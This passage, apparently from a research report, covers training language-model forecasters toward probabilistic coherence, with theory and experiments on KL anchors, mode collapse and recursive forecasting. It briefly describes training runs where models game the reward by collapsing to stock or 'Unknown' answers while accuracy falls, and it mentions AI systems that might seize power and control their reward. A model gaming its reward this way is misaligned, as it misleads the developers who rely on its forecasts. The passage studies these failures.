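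*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) tests a balance term in training by majority vote, where models sometimes end up giving the same answer to every problem. Ding traces this to parameters that affect all the answers at once. In his model, each problem has its own parameter, which receives only a small share of the training signal, while a shared parameter receives the signal from every problem. While many answers are uncertain, a small random shift in the shared parameter toward "yes" changes some of the majority votes, which reinforce the shift. With more problems, each one settles more slowly, so the shift has more time to grow. In Ding's simulations, the initial majority answer was right for 80% of problems. In the runs that collapsed, the reward rose almost to its maximum while accuracy fell to 50%.

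In these simulations, the balance term prevented the collapse when its weight was above about 0.5, and accuracy stayed where it would have been if each problem had settled on its own majority answer. The term has no effect while the answers are evenly split, and it counteracts any shift toward the same answer. Ding warns that it is inappropriate when the true answers are heavily skewed.

The balance term helped a real network much less. Ding trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to judge whether the sum of three digits was greater than the sum of three others. The balance term again stopped the network from giving one answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance. Ding attributes this to the many ways a network can shift a large number of answers together, some of which keep the split between yes and no even. When the balance term blocked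 the shift toward a single answer, the network shifted in another way, and its answers became confident and balanced but followed a pattern unrelated to the sums. A skewed base rate can't explain this failure, since nearly half of such comparisons are true. Ding did not test pretrained language models, whose existing knowledge might favor a better pattern.

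## What happens when the forecaster is held to its pretrained beliefs?

A pretrained language model can already produce forecasts for most questions, and many of them are well informed. A prior anchor is meant to preserve these forecasts by penalizing any move away from them. In the simplest version, which needs no further training, a developer adjusts the model's existing forecasts only as much as necessary to make them coherent.

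### The nearest coherent forecast

Suppose exactly one of two candidates will win, and a forecaster gives them 0.9 and 0.3. The nearest coherent forecast is 0.8 and 0.2.

| Winner | Squared errors before | Squared errors after |
|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10 | 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08 |
| Second candidate | 0.81 + 0.49 = 1.30 | 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28 |

The total falls by 0.02, or 0.01 per question, whoever wins. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved that under any continuous proper scoring rule, every incoherent forecast can be replaced by a coherent one with a better total score in every world. Any alternative to a coherent forecast, however, scores worse in at least one world. De Finetti had already studied the case of squared error, and Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results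 for Proper Scoring Rules*, showed that a condition weaker than continuity is enough.

For squared error, the proof is a piece of geometry. Let $p$ be the original forecast, $p^*$ the nearest coherent one, and $w$ the list of ones and zeros for any world. Then

$$\|p^*-w\|^2\le\|p-w\|^2-\|p-p^*\|^2 .$$

The coherent set is convex and contains every world. Since $p^*$ is the point in the set closest to $p$, the lines from $p^*$ to $p$ and from $p^*$ to any world meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. The inequality then follows from Pythagoras' theorem. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* points out that the same argument works for any larger closed convex set that contains all the worlds. So a developer who corrects only some inconsistencies, such as those between statements and their negations, still gets an improvement.

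Which coherent forecast is "nearest" depends on the scoring rule. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) restates the theorem with a matching distance measure for each rule. For the logarithmic score, finding the nearest forecast means averaging log-odds instead of probabilities, so 0.9 and 0.3 become about 0.82 and 0.18.

If the forecast moves a distance $d$ on $n$ questions, the total squared error is guaranteed to fall by at least $d^2$ and can fall by at most $d^2+2d\sqrt n$, so a nearly coherent forecaster has almost nothing to gain. A forecaster that gives two candidates probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 when the first is the strong favorite gains nothing, because its forecasts are wrong but already coherent.

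The theorem also guarantees an improvement only in the total squared error, not in the error on each question. When the first candidate wins, the squared error on the question about her rises from 0.01 to 0.04, but the total still improves because the error on the question about her rival falls by more.

### Testing the repair on real models

ArbitrageForecaster, Paleka and colleagues' wrapper around GPT-4o-mini, takes the model's answers to a set of related questions and finds the coherent answers that an opponent would use to bet against them. It returns only the corrected answer to the first question. One round doesn't guarantee consistency. If a model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase of it and 0.7 to a paraphrase of that paraphrase, the wrapper answers about 0.55 to the first and 0.65 to the second. The researchers therefore applied the wrapper to its own output, up to four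 times. The table gives the average violations on news questions, and lower is better in every column.

| Correction, four rounds | Negation | Paraphrase | Conditional | All ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.062 | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.131 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.024 | 0.002 | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.077 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
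| Expected evidence | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Each correction worked on its own target. Correcting negation, however, doubled the violations of the conditional check and made the forecasts less accurate.

The loss of accuracy is compatible with the theorem, because the Brier score in the table counts only the original questions. Suppose the model gives 10% to an event and 30% to its negation, and the event doesn't happen. The nearest coherent pair is 40% and 60%. The total squared error falls from 0.50 to 0.32, but the error on the original question rises from 0.01 to 0.16. If a model answers negated questions worse than ordinary ones, making the two coherent carries errors from the negated answers into the ordinary ones, which may have happened here. When Yuan and colleagues corrected whole sets of forecasts and scored every question, as described earlier, the average score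 improved slightly.

The expected-evidence correction lowered the average violation on all ten checks and gave the best Brier score. But it also makes the model reason about several related events before answering, which could improve its forecasts even if no rule of probability were applied. Paleka and colleagues suggest comparing it with a model that only reasons about the same related questions first. Cost limited their tests, since using all ten checks takes 49 model calls per question, and four nested rounds would cost about $2,500 per question even with a small model.

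*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* tested a one-step correction on the untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B, using 206 pairs of statements about real subjects. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% on pairs of a statement and its negation, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% on pairs of two wordings of the same statement. This is again consistent with the theorem, because accuracy depends only on which side of 50% an answer falls. If a model assigns a true statement a probability of 55% in one wording and 5% in the other, one answer is right. Moving both to 30% lowers the total squared error from 1.105 to 0.98 but makes both answers wrong.

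A correction can also rely on a theory of where the incoherence comes from. In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) propose that models are suggestible, meaning that when a model knows little about a subject, seeing a claim in the prompt makes it more confident in that claim. It might give a 60% chance that an actor was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, a 60% chance that the same actor was born in 1990. Wang and Stengel-Eskin had Qwen3-8B rate its confidence in ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions. As the theory predicts, the ten confidences added up to more, on average, for questions the model got wrong than for those it got right.

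The method has the model generate rival answers. If the model's total confidence across the main and rival answers is above 1, the method divides its confidence in the main answer by that total. It then averages the result with the share of sampled answers that agree with the main one. This lowered calibration error by an average of 0.077 on one set of trivia questions and 0.092 on another, compared with the best alternative.

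The theorem uses a different correction from division, which can increase the error. Dividing 0.9 and 0.3 by their sum gives 0.75 and 0.25, and if the first candidate wins, the total squared error rises from 0.10 to 0.125. Division improves forecasts only if suggestibility has inflated the competing answers by about the same factor.

### Repairing a worldview

*The best forecasters agree with themselves*, an analysis by the forecasting-agent developer FutureSearch, describes a much looser repair. Suppose an agent gives an 8% probability to Russia invading a European country other than Ukraine, and 7% to Russia invading Austria. These forecasts are coherent, so the arbitrage profit is zero, but they imply a 7/8 chance that Russia invades Austria if it invades any of these countries. A sensible repair raises the first probability a little and lowers the second a lot.

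FutureSearch had a model check nine agents' forecasts for problems of this kind, in date order so that no repair could draw on later questions. All nine agents' Brier scores improved, by 0.0003 to 0.0031, and four of the improvements were statistically significant. On the forecasts the model changed, the average gain was 0.0048. These gains are small, but 0.003 is about the gap between second and fourth place on the company's leaderboard. Agents whose forecasts needed more repair tended to gain more (rank correlation of about 0.8).

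The reviewing model needs background knowledge about Russia and Austria to make these repairs, since the rules of probability would equally allow an agent to lower the first number to 7%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from using that knowledge to reconsider the forecasts. FutureSearch also acknowledges that the measure depends on the individual forecasts being reasonable to begin with.

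### The penalty used in reinforcement learning

The repairs so far adjust forecasts after the model has made them. To train the model itself, developers usually add a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the original model's probability of writing answer $y$, and $\pi(y)$ is the trained model's, the divergence is

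$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} .$$

The divergence is zero if the two models behave identically. If the original model outputs "yes" half the time and the trained one outputs it 90% of the time, the divergence is about 0.37.

Maximizing a reward with nothing to oppose it tends to produce repetitive or degenerate text. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, give this as the usual reason for the penalty. With a reward $R(y)$ and a penalty of weight $\beta$, training maximizes

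$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the optimum. At the best $\pi$, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't change the objective, so $R(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$ must be the same for every answer. Solving for $\pi$ gives

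$$\pi^*(y)=\frac1Z\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) interprets this formula as a Bayesian update, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) specifies that $e^{R(y)/\beta}$ takes the place of the likelihood and $\pi^*$ is the posterior.

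Now let $y$ be a complete set of answers to related questions, and let the reward be minus its arbitrage profit. Suppose the original model produces one coherent set three times as often as another. Both have a reward of zero, so the optimum multiplies both probabilities by the same factor and the ratio stays at three to one. A set with a profit of 0.10, like the 60/60 forecast, becomes less likely relative to the coherent sets, by a factor of $e^5$, or about 150, at $\beta=0.02$.

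Anchoring the forecaster to its pretrained beliefs has an advantage over a consistency reward without an anchor, with or without a confidence term. If the original model usually gives informed answers, the anchored model will too. However, if the original model assigned a false but coherent set of answers three times the probability of the true set, the anchored model will keep that ratio. The anchor adds no information to the prior, so it can't correct a mistake that is already coherent.

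The penalty can apply to the text a model writes or to its forecast probabilities. In experiments such as E-A1, which read the forecast from the first word of the answer, a KL penalty would act on the forecast directly. With a heavy weight on consistency, the optimum for the forecaster that starts at 0.9 and 0.3 is again 0.82 and 0.18, the nearest coherent forecast under the logarithmic score.

### How a stock answer can win

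When a model writes its forecast as a number, the penalty discourages changes in how often it writes each number, and this can favor an uninformative answer. For example, a model asked about an event with a true chance of 80% might write "50%" by default 40% of the time. The other 60% of the time, it thinks the question through and writes "70%", "80%" or "90%" equally often. Its average forecast is 68%.

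The designer asks the question in two wordings and requires the same number both times. The model writes "50%" twice with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and each of the three other numbers twice with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If the reward eliminates all mismatched pairs and the anchor preserves the odds among the rest, the probability of "50%" rises from 40% to 0.16/0.28, or 57%, only because the model was already most likely to repeat that answer. With $k$ wordings, the probability is $2^k/(2^k+3)$.

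| Number of wordings | Share of "50%" | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 68% |
| 2 | 57% | 63% |
| 3 | 73% | 58% |
| 5 | 91% | 53% |
| 10 | 99.7% | 50% |

The formula for the optimum holds exactly here, since the matched pairs keep their prior odds of four to one. But the odds between single answers were only two to one, and every extra wording doubles the odds, so adding more checks makes the collapse worse.

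The calculation assumes the model can coordinate its answers across wordings, as it could if it saw them in one prompt. If it answers each wording separately, it can match reliably only by settling on a single number. Let the reward be 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, with a penalty of weight $\beta$ on each of the two answers. If the model treats both wordings alike, each number's share of the answers at the optimum, $x_i$, is proportional to its original share times $e^{x_i/\beta}$. The share of "50%" answers rises from 40% to 47% at $\beta=1$, and to about 97% at $\beta=0.25$.

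A reward based on arbitrage profit penalizes near misses only lightly. Answering "70%" and "80%" for the same event incurs a penalty of 0.05. Against the model's original mix of answers, the average penalty is 0.09 for "50%" and 0.07 for "70%", so training at first favors "70%". The answer with the lowest average penalty is always the median of what the model writes, so a stock answer becomes the best choice again if it makes up more than half of the model's answers.

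*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that a KL penalty only opposes the pressure to collapse and needs careful tuning. Its remedy is to divide each reward by the current probability of the outcome, so that frequent answers lose their advantage. That wouldn't work in this example. An answer of "50%" matches 40% of the time and "80%" matches 20% of the time, so dividing by their frequencies gives both an average reward of 1. This removes the incentive to agree along with the stock answer's advantage.

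*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) measured the trade-off in training on tasks with checkable solutions. At the heaviest penalty tested, a small model did well on a task called PantryPlan, scoring 0.931 for solution diversity and solving 82.5% of problems within eight attempts. The original model's diversity was already 0.91, so staying close to it kept diversity high. On another task, MathIR, the model solved only 20.7% of problems under the same penalty, compared with 81.6% under a method that had it rehearse correct solutions it had found during training.

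### Whose beliefs are they?

A prior anchor also needs a definition of what the model believed, and the answer may depend on how one asks. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* proves that this would be true even of a model that imitated its training text perfectly. Imagine a corpus by two authors who write equally often. The first always asserts a statement, and the second always denies it. Each author is consistent, but they differ in style. The first writes in style A with probability $(1+\rho)/2$ and in style B otherwise, and the second does the reverse. A perfect imitator therefore gives the statement these probabilities:

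$$q(A)=\frac{1+\rho}{2},\qquad q(B)=\frac{1-\rho}{2}.$$

With $\rho=0.6$, the imitator assigns 80% when the question is in style A and 20% when it is in style B. An opponent buys a ticket for 20 cents in style B and sells the same ticket for 80 cents in style A. The payouts cancel, so the opponent makes a profit of $\rho$, or 60 cents, whether or not the statement is true. The profit per unit staked is $\rho/2$. More text or a larger model wouldn't help, because the imitator already imitates perfectly.

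*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* agrees that, within the corpus, style is evidence about who is writing, so one could argue that the imitator is reasonable to use it. That argument doesn't extend to a deployed model, because the person asking a question chooses the wording freely, and that choice is not evidence of whether the statement is true.

The measurements are consistent with this account but don't prove it. The average guaranteed profit between yes-or-no questions in Russian and true-or-false questions in English was 0.151 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 0.021 for the 3-billion-parameter version and 0.064 for the 7-billion-parameter version, so it didn't fall steadily with size. Suggestibility or inability in one of the languages could produce similar gaps.

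A penalty that anchors each wording separately would pull the imitator toward 80% in one style and 20% in the other, while the consistency reward pulls the two answers together. If the consistency reward dominates and both wordings carry the same weight, the compromise is the average of the two log-odds, which corresponds to 50% here. If instead three quarters of the text comes from the author who asserts the statement, the imitator says 92% in style A and 43% in style B, and the compromise is exactly 75%. In this model, the anchored and consistent answer always equals the share of the text that asserts the statement.

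The pretrained model's beliefs are a sensible starting point if most writers are right. On questions about 2050, a forecaster held to those beliefs would report how popular a prediction is among writers. The developer can improve the original model's forecasts by choosing what text it is given. If the trained forecaster is given recent news articles, the original model should be given them too when the penalty is computed. Otherwise, the penalty will discourage legitimate updates as strongly as it discourages collapse.

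### When the prior defines coherence

In all of these methods, the rules of probability define coherence and the prior only limits how far the answers move. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, give the prior a larger role. Their method, internal coherence maximization, labels a set of claims true or false so that a pretrained model can predict each label from all the others. It maximizes

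$$\alpha\sum_i \log P\big(y_i\mid x_i,\ \text{all other labeled claims}\big)-I,$$

where $x_i$ is a claim, $y_i$ its label, $I$ the number of logical contradictions among the labels, and $\alpha$ a weight. The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step it picks a claim, gives it the label the model finds most likely in view of the rest, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score improves, and occasionally even if it doesn't, so as not to get stuck.

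Wen and colleagues compared models trained on these labels against contrast-consistent search and against models trained on human-made or known labels. The figures are percentages of correct judgments.

| Task | Contrast-consistent search | Internal coherence | Training on given labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this math solution correct? | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| Is this answer to a tricky question true? | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
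| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

The method outperformed the crowdworker labels in the last row. When asked directly, the pretrained models often did no better than guessing on these tasks, even with a carefully designed prompt. A prior can therefore contain much more information than a model's first answers reveal, and anchoring the forecaster to those answers could preserve their errors.

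The method avoids the relabeling problem, in which every informed forecaster has a misinformed counterpart with the same score. Wen and colleagues illustrate this with two pairs of opposite claims. One pair says that lying is more harmless than honesty and that honesty is more harmless than lying, and the other makes the same comparisons between cheating on software tests and writing correct code. Logical consistency requires only that the two claims in each pair get different labels. But the pretrained model has learned what "harmless" means, so labels that favor honesty and correct code are more predictable to the model than the reverse.

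The method can't find a concept the model doesn't already associate with the question. In a test by Wen and colleagues, the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, and the method did no better than chance. It can also score well by giving every claim the same label, because "true" is easy to predict for one claim when every other claim is labeled "true". Without the check for contradictions, it did this almost every time on the comparison of replies, but rarely on the tricky questions.

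Forecasting would be harder than any of these tasks. The method assigns definite labels, so an event with a 70% chance has no correct label when the forecaster answers. Like contrast-consistent search, the method may also pick up a commentator's opinion instead of what will happen.

### Two theories of self-improvement

Two papers offer explanations for why a model can improve by becoming more coherent. In *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement*, Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2025) study models that should respond identically to equivalent prompts. They replace the original model with its projection, the nearest model that meets this requirement, and prove that the result is closer to an ideal model, provided the ideal is also coherent. They also prove a partial converse, that any mechanism with a similar guarantee must in effect be a projection of this kind.

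The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it holds for every coherent ideal at once. In the example of the two candidates, moving from 0.9 and 0.3 to 0.8 and 0.2 reduces the squared distance to the truth by 0.02, but it reduces the squared distance to every other coherent forecast by the same amount. The distance to 80/20 falls from 0.02 to zero, the distance to 50/50 from 0.20 to 0.18, and the distance to 10/90 from 1.00 to 0.98.

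*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* defines coherence differently, as the log probability that a prior gives to a complete set of answers. This is equivalent to measuring how briefly the answers can be described to someone who knows the prior. For example, a set with probability 1/8 takes three bits. The paper treats internal coherence maximization as a closely related method that predicts each answer from all the others, instead of only from those before it.

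The set of answers with the shortest description can be unlikely to be right. Suppose a prior gives a 1% chance to a simple story in which the answer to each of 100 questions is yes. Otherwise, the questions are independent, and each has one answer that is 90% likely. Describing the simple story takes about 6.6 bits, while giving the 90% answer to every question takes about 15, because each answer is uncertain. A search for the single most coherent set would therefore choose the story, even though it has a 99% chance of being false under the prior.

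Sampling can avoid this. The paper's algorithm repeatedly redraws one answer given all the others, and a setting $\beta$, unrelated to the penalty weight above, controls how strongly it favors coherent sets. At $\beta=1$, it draws each set with its prior probability, so the simple story comes up 1% of the time. A forecaster could report how often each event happens in these samples, and its answers would be coherent and as informed as the prior. At $\beta=2$, the algorithm squares every probability before normalizing, and the simple story makes up more than 99.99% of the samples.

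The paper's main theorem concerns a learner that also has $N$ correct answers. The learner maximizes its accuracy on them minus a penalty for long descriptions,

$$\sqrt{\frac{-2\log_2 P+\log_2 e+\log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}} ,$$

where $P$ is the prior probability of its complete set of answers and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. The theorem states that the best prior for the worst case is the one closest to the process that generates the true answers, and the paper argues that a pretrained model is the closest available. In the example with the simple story, a few questions that resolved no would be enough to rule the story out. But $N$ is in the denominator, so the penalty grows without limit as the number of known answers falls, and with none the theorem guarantees nothing.

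## How far do a few resolved questions fix the rest?

An outcome anchor adds an accuracy reward on questions whose answers are known, so a forecaster loses reward for getting them wrong even if its forecasts are coherent. It can therefore correct coherent mistakes, which a consistency reward or a prior anchor cannot. The effect on the remaining questions depends partly on their logical links to the known ones and partly on what the model learns from the known answers.

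### What follows by logic

A known outcome rules out every world that contradicts it. In the election example, if the candidate loses, only the world in which her margin is below 1% remains, so the question about a 5% margin is settled too. If the developer learns only that she won by at least 1%, two worlds remain, and a coherent forecaster can give the 5% margin any probability from 0 to 1. With ten logically independent questions, three known outcomes cut the number of worlds from 1,024 to 128 but don't constrain the other seven answers.

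Questions with deadlines are similarly lopsided. If a country adopts the euro by 2030, that also settles whether it adopts the euro by 2050, but if it doesn't, the later question stays open. Logic alone therefore settles few distant questions except those about events that have already happened, which no longer need a forecast.

Reliable probabilities can also restrict linked questions. Suppose past data put the chance of a recession next year, $P(A)$, at 30%, and the chance of unemployment above 6% in a recession, $P(B\mid A)$, at 50%. If $x$ is the chance of high unemployment without a recession, then

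$$P(B)=0.3\times 0.5+0.7x .$$

The data don't constrain $x$, so $P(B)$ can lie anywhere from 0.15 to 0.85. The width of this range is the probability that no recession happens. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* restates Walley's general method for finding the lowest and highest probabilities that a coherent forecast could give a question while matching the fixed numbers.

The restriction weakens with every further link. Suppose the government has a 50% chance of losing the next election if unemployment is high, and nothing is known about its chances otherwise. Its overall chance of losing can then be anywhere from 7.5% to 92.5%. Most questions about 2050 have no logical link to the known ones, so their probabilities can still be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

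Swapping yes and no on questions that aren't linked to any resolved question still leaves the combined reward unchanged. Training on known answers can improve these forecasts only if it changes something the model also uses to make them, such as how it weighs evidence. Whether that happens can only be determined by experiment.

### Adding known answers to the arbitrage penalty

In E-A1, half the runs with an arbitrage penalty collapsed, although the model was also learning facts. The follow-up, E-A1b, added an accuracy term for the statements in the bets themselves. For each statement with a known answer $t$ (1 if true, 0 if false), the loss included $0.5\,(p-t)^2$, and the target for its negation was $1-t$. Statements about invented places and people had no accuracy term, because an honest answer to them is about 50%. E-A1b scored the model's accuracy and consistency on separate validation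 questions every 200 steps and kept the best-scoring version.

The table gives averages over ten runs for the control and for a penalty weight of 0.3, and over four runs for a weight of 1.

| Measure | Before training | Facts only | Penalty 0.3 and accuracy term | Penalty 1 and accuracy term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median profit on a statement and its negation | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 | 0.0003 |
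| Mean profit across question formats | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.041 | 0.058 |
| Accuracy on single facts | 0.553 | 0.832 | 0.848 | 0.850 |
| Accuracy on chained questions | 0.730 | 0.940 | 0.914 | 0.951 |

Eight of the ten runs at a weight of 0.3 avoided collapse, just meeting the target set in advance. One of the other two clearly deteriorated, and the second scored 0.840 on chained questions, slightly below the required 0.85. Unlike in E-A1, the penalty did not make the model less accurate, though the model's small advantage over the control on single facts could easily be chance.

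The runs at a weight of 1 are the fairest comparison with E-A1, which used the same weight and averaged only 0.704 on chained questions. Even in this comparison, the accuracy term may not explain the whole difference. These runs also kept the best version from each run, which can avoid the effect of a collapse late in training, and E-A1 had no such step. Choosing the best version requires known answers, as the accuracy term does, so a developer without any could not have used either.

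E-A1b is limited evidence about distant questions because it supplied answers for the same real-world statements that it penalized for inconsistency, which nobody can do for questions about 2050. The test facts were new to the model, but they came from the same templates as the training facts and covered the same few subjects. The invented statements received a consistency penalty without an accuracy term, as distant questions would. But they have no true answers, so they can't be used to test whether accuracy spreads to questions without an accuracy term.

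### What each term contributes

E-A3 removed the arbitrage penalty and kept the accuracy term, to see which of the two had made the model consistent.

| Training | Median profit on negation | Mean profit across formats |
|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Facts and accuracy term | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Facts, accuracy term and penalty | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

The accuracy term alone removed more than half of the incoherence on negation, as expected, because its targets for a statement and its negation always add up to 1. But it did not improve consistency across formats. One plausible reason is that an accuracy term scores each answer separately, so when the model hasn't learned a fact, the term doesn't reward it for giving the same answer in Russian as in English. A developer who wants both accuracy and consistency therefore has a reason to combine known answers with a consistency penalty.

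The same combination worked on Phi-3.5-mini, a model from another family. Five of six runs stayed informative, and accuracy on facts was 0.822, compared with 0.776 for the control. The consistency also carried over to a phrasing of negation not used in training, where the median profit was 0.0052, compared with 0.126 for the control. For the trained phrasing, the median profit was practically zero.

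The larger Qwen2.5-7B needed different settings. With the small model's settings, one of its four runs collapsed to 51% accuracy on single facts, barely better than guessing. Raising the weight on accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8 worked as well as halving the penalty weight, and none of the four retuned runs collapsed. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because if each run had a 25% chance of collapse, all four would still avoid it 32% of the time. The retuning also depended on test questions with known answers, which were needed to detect the collapse.

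Another experiment, E-A2, used a small neural network to find the best bet instead of calculating it exactly. The network divided a fixed budget among eight bets. Four exploited real logical relations, and four were decoys, such as a bet that treated "not Q" as the negation of an unrelated statement P. A decoy can't guarantee a profit, because P and Q can be true or false in any combination. The network received only the model's prices and surface features such as negation words and overlapping vocabulary. It learned to place 75% of its budget on real relations, up from about 50%.

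The model trained against this network was about as consistent as one trained against the exact calculation, and its accuracy on single facts was 0.836. Its accuracy on chained questions was only 0.735, about the same as before training. The result matters for forecasting because questions about the world rarely come with a list of their logical relations, although the program that scored the network's bets did have one.

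### Training on outcomes alone

Evidence from the opposite direction comes from OpenForecaster, the model that *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* trained on outcomes alone. The 15% fall in its arbitrage violations was on questions that resolve as late as 2028, well beyond those it had trained on. On the measure that allows for noise, violations fell by only 4%. (The paper's main text gives 44% and 19%, but its detailed results support only the smaller figures.)

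Violations of the negation check rose by 46% on the first measure and 37% on the second, and violations of the "or" check rose by 28% on the second. The two conditional checks, which correlated most strongly with accuracy in the earlier comparison of models, did not improve much either. On the second measure, violations of one fell by 2% and violations of the other rose by 1%.

The negation result seems to conflict with E-A3, where an accuracy term made negation more consistent. The training data may explain the difference. E-A3 trained on statements and their negations, whereas OpenForecaster trained on about 52,000 open-ended questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister, and only 2,000 yes-or-no questions. Training on outcomes seems to improve consistency mainly when the training questions resemble the consistency checks.

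Accuracy didn't carry over well between question formats either, even though all the questions were about events in the near future. In a side experiment, the researchers trained the same starting model on either 20,000 open-ended questions or 20,000 yes-or-no questions. They scored open-ended forecasts so that higher was better and an answer with zero confidence earned 0. Training on open-ended questions raised this score from −0.009 to 0.086, while training on yes-or-no questions raised it only to 0.004. Training on open-ended questions alone did not improve forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting platform.

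After forecasting training, OpenForecaster's confidence also matched its accuracy better on general tests of facts and reasoning, which gives some reason to hope that its answers on distant questions would be better calibrated too. But a forecaster that always gives the base rate is also well calibrated, so good calibration would not show that the model can tell likely distant events from unlikely ones.

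A reward for accuracy can also encourage empty answers. When Tan and colleagues rewarded only a Brier-type score, their model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Adding a reward for correct answers cut this to about 4%.

### Coherence as a supporting reward

Lee and colleagues suggest two ways to generate the related questions for their auxiliary coherence reward. A language model could write them from what was known on the forecast date, or it could write them after the event, about developments that influenced the result. A fact-checking model would then determine the answers.

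In this form, the supporting reward mainly provides more outcomes. A question about the October polls resolves before the election, so it gives an earlier signal. But it has no strict logical link to the result, since a candidate can lead in October and lose in November. The reward would therefore require a judgment about how closely the two answers should agree, which the rules of probability don't determine. Lee and colleagues did not test the idea.

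*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) includes in its reward a penalty for forecast changes that the evidence doesn't support. One trained model gave more than 90% confidence in 21% of its forecasts, about as often as the original model, so the penalty had not simply made it cautious. Another trained model was right in 27 of the 29 cases where it was at least 90% confident. The test used 126 prediction-market questions with known results, so it can't show how the models would handle questions that take decades to resolve.

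Lee and colleagues also consider rewarding a forecast for agreeing with the model's own later forecast. A forecast made two months later can reflect two months of news, while a second one made the same day adds no information. They would extend this to questions without clear resolution criteria, such as whether ChatGPT has been good for English education, but no outcome would ever correct the later forecast on such a question.

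### Chaining forecasts until one resolves

*Recursive forecasting*, a post by Arun published by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, develops this idea into a chain that ends with an outcome. It addresses models that can forecast well but only try to when the reward comes soon after the answer. For a November election, the model predicts in August what it will say in September, and in September what it will say in October. In October it forecasts the result. The August and September predictions are each rewarded for being close to the next one, and the October forecast is rewarded according to the election result. A comment on the forum post *higher order forecasts* suggests a similar chain for human forecasters on questions about 2050, with one link per year.

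To see why this could work, let $f_t$ be the forecast at step $t$, $I_t$ the information available then, and $Y$ the outcome, coded 0 or 1. With a Brier reward, the best last forecast is the true chance given the information at that point. The best earlier forecast is the expected value of the next one:

$$f_{T-1}=\mathbb E[Y\mid I_{T-1}],\qquad f_t=\mathbb E[f_{t+1}\mid I_t].$$

Substituting each forecast into the one before it gives $f_t=\mathbb E[Y\mid I_t]$, so every forecast is the best estimate of the outcome given the information available at the time. Suppose that in August a candidate has a 60% chance of leading in October, and that she will win with probability 80% if she leads then and 30% if she doesn't. The best August forecast of her winning is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 60%.

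The second equation is the martingale condition again, and a forecaster that repeats any fixed number satisfies it. Only the final outcome makes one number better than another. If the October forecasts are 10 percentage points too high, at 90% and 40%, the best-rewarded August forecast becomes 70%. The forecasts still agree with each other, so the error shows only once the votes are counted.

A single election shows very little, because a candidate could win or lose whether her chance was 60% or 70%. A developer would need about a hundred independent results to tell these two probabilities apart with reasonable confidence. The developer can therefore use outcomes to correct the average error over many similar chains, but not to verify the forecast in any one of them.

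Arun also notes that a bias can build up along the chain. If the model adds two percentage points of optimism at each step and expects its later forecasts to do the same, the bias reaches 48 points after 24 yearly steps. Arun expects training to correct this quickly, because each added bias creates a visible mismatch with the next forecast. This correction works for a bias that enters at every step, but an error in the last forecast creates no mismatch until the outcome is known.

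Until a question about 2050 resolves in 2050, the chain is a consistency reward, and each yearly comparison still takes a year. Arun presents the method mainly as an incentive for a model that already forecasts well and predicts that its developers will keep the chain going. The final measurement must also be trustworthy. If the question is whether AI systems will seize power, those systems might later control the reward, so Arun would mostly limit the method to events that resolve well before any takeover.

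*AlphaBet* avoids accumulating errors by scoring the forecast from every date against the eventual outcome. It trained on 1,028 events, with about four forecast dates for each, and did better than the same method with one date per event. But its forecast dates covered only seven months, and no forecast could earn a reward until its event resolved. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, describe the choice between market prices and outcomes as a trade-off between variance and bias. The same trade-off applies to later forecasts, which are less noisy than a single yes-or-no outcome but pass on any bias they contain.

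### Which questions resolve?

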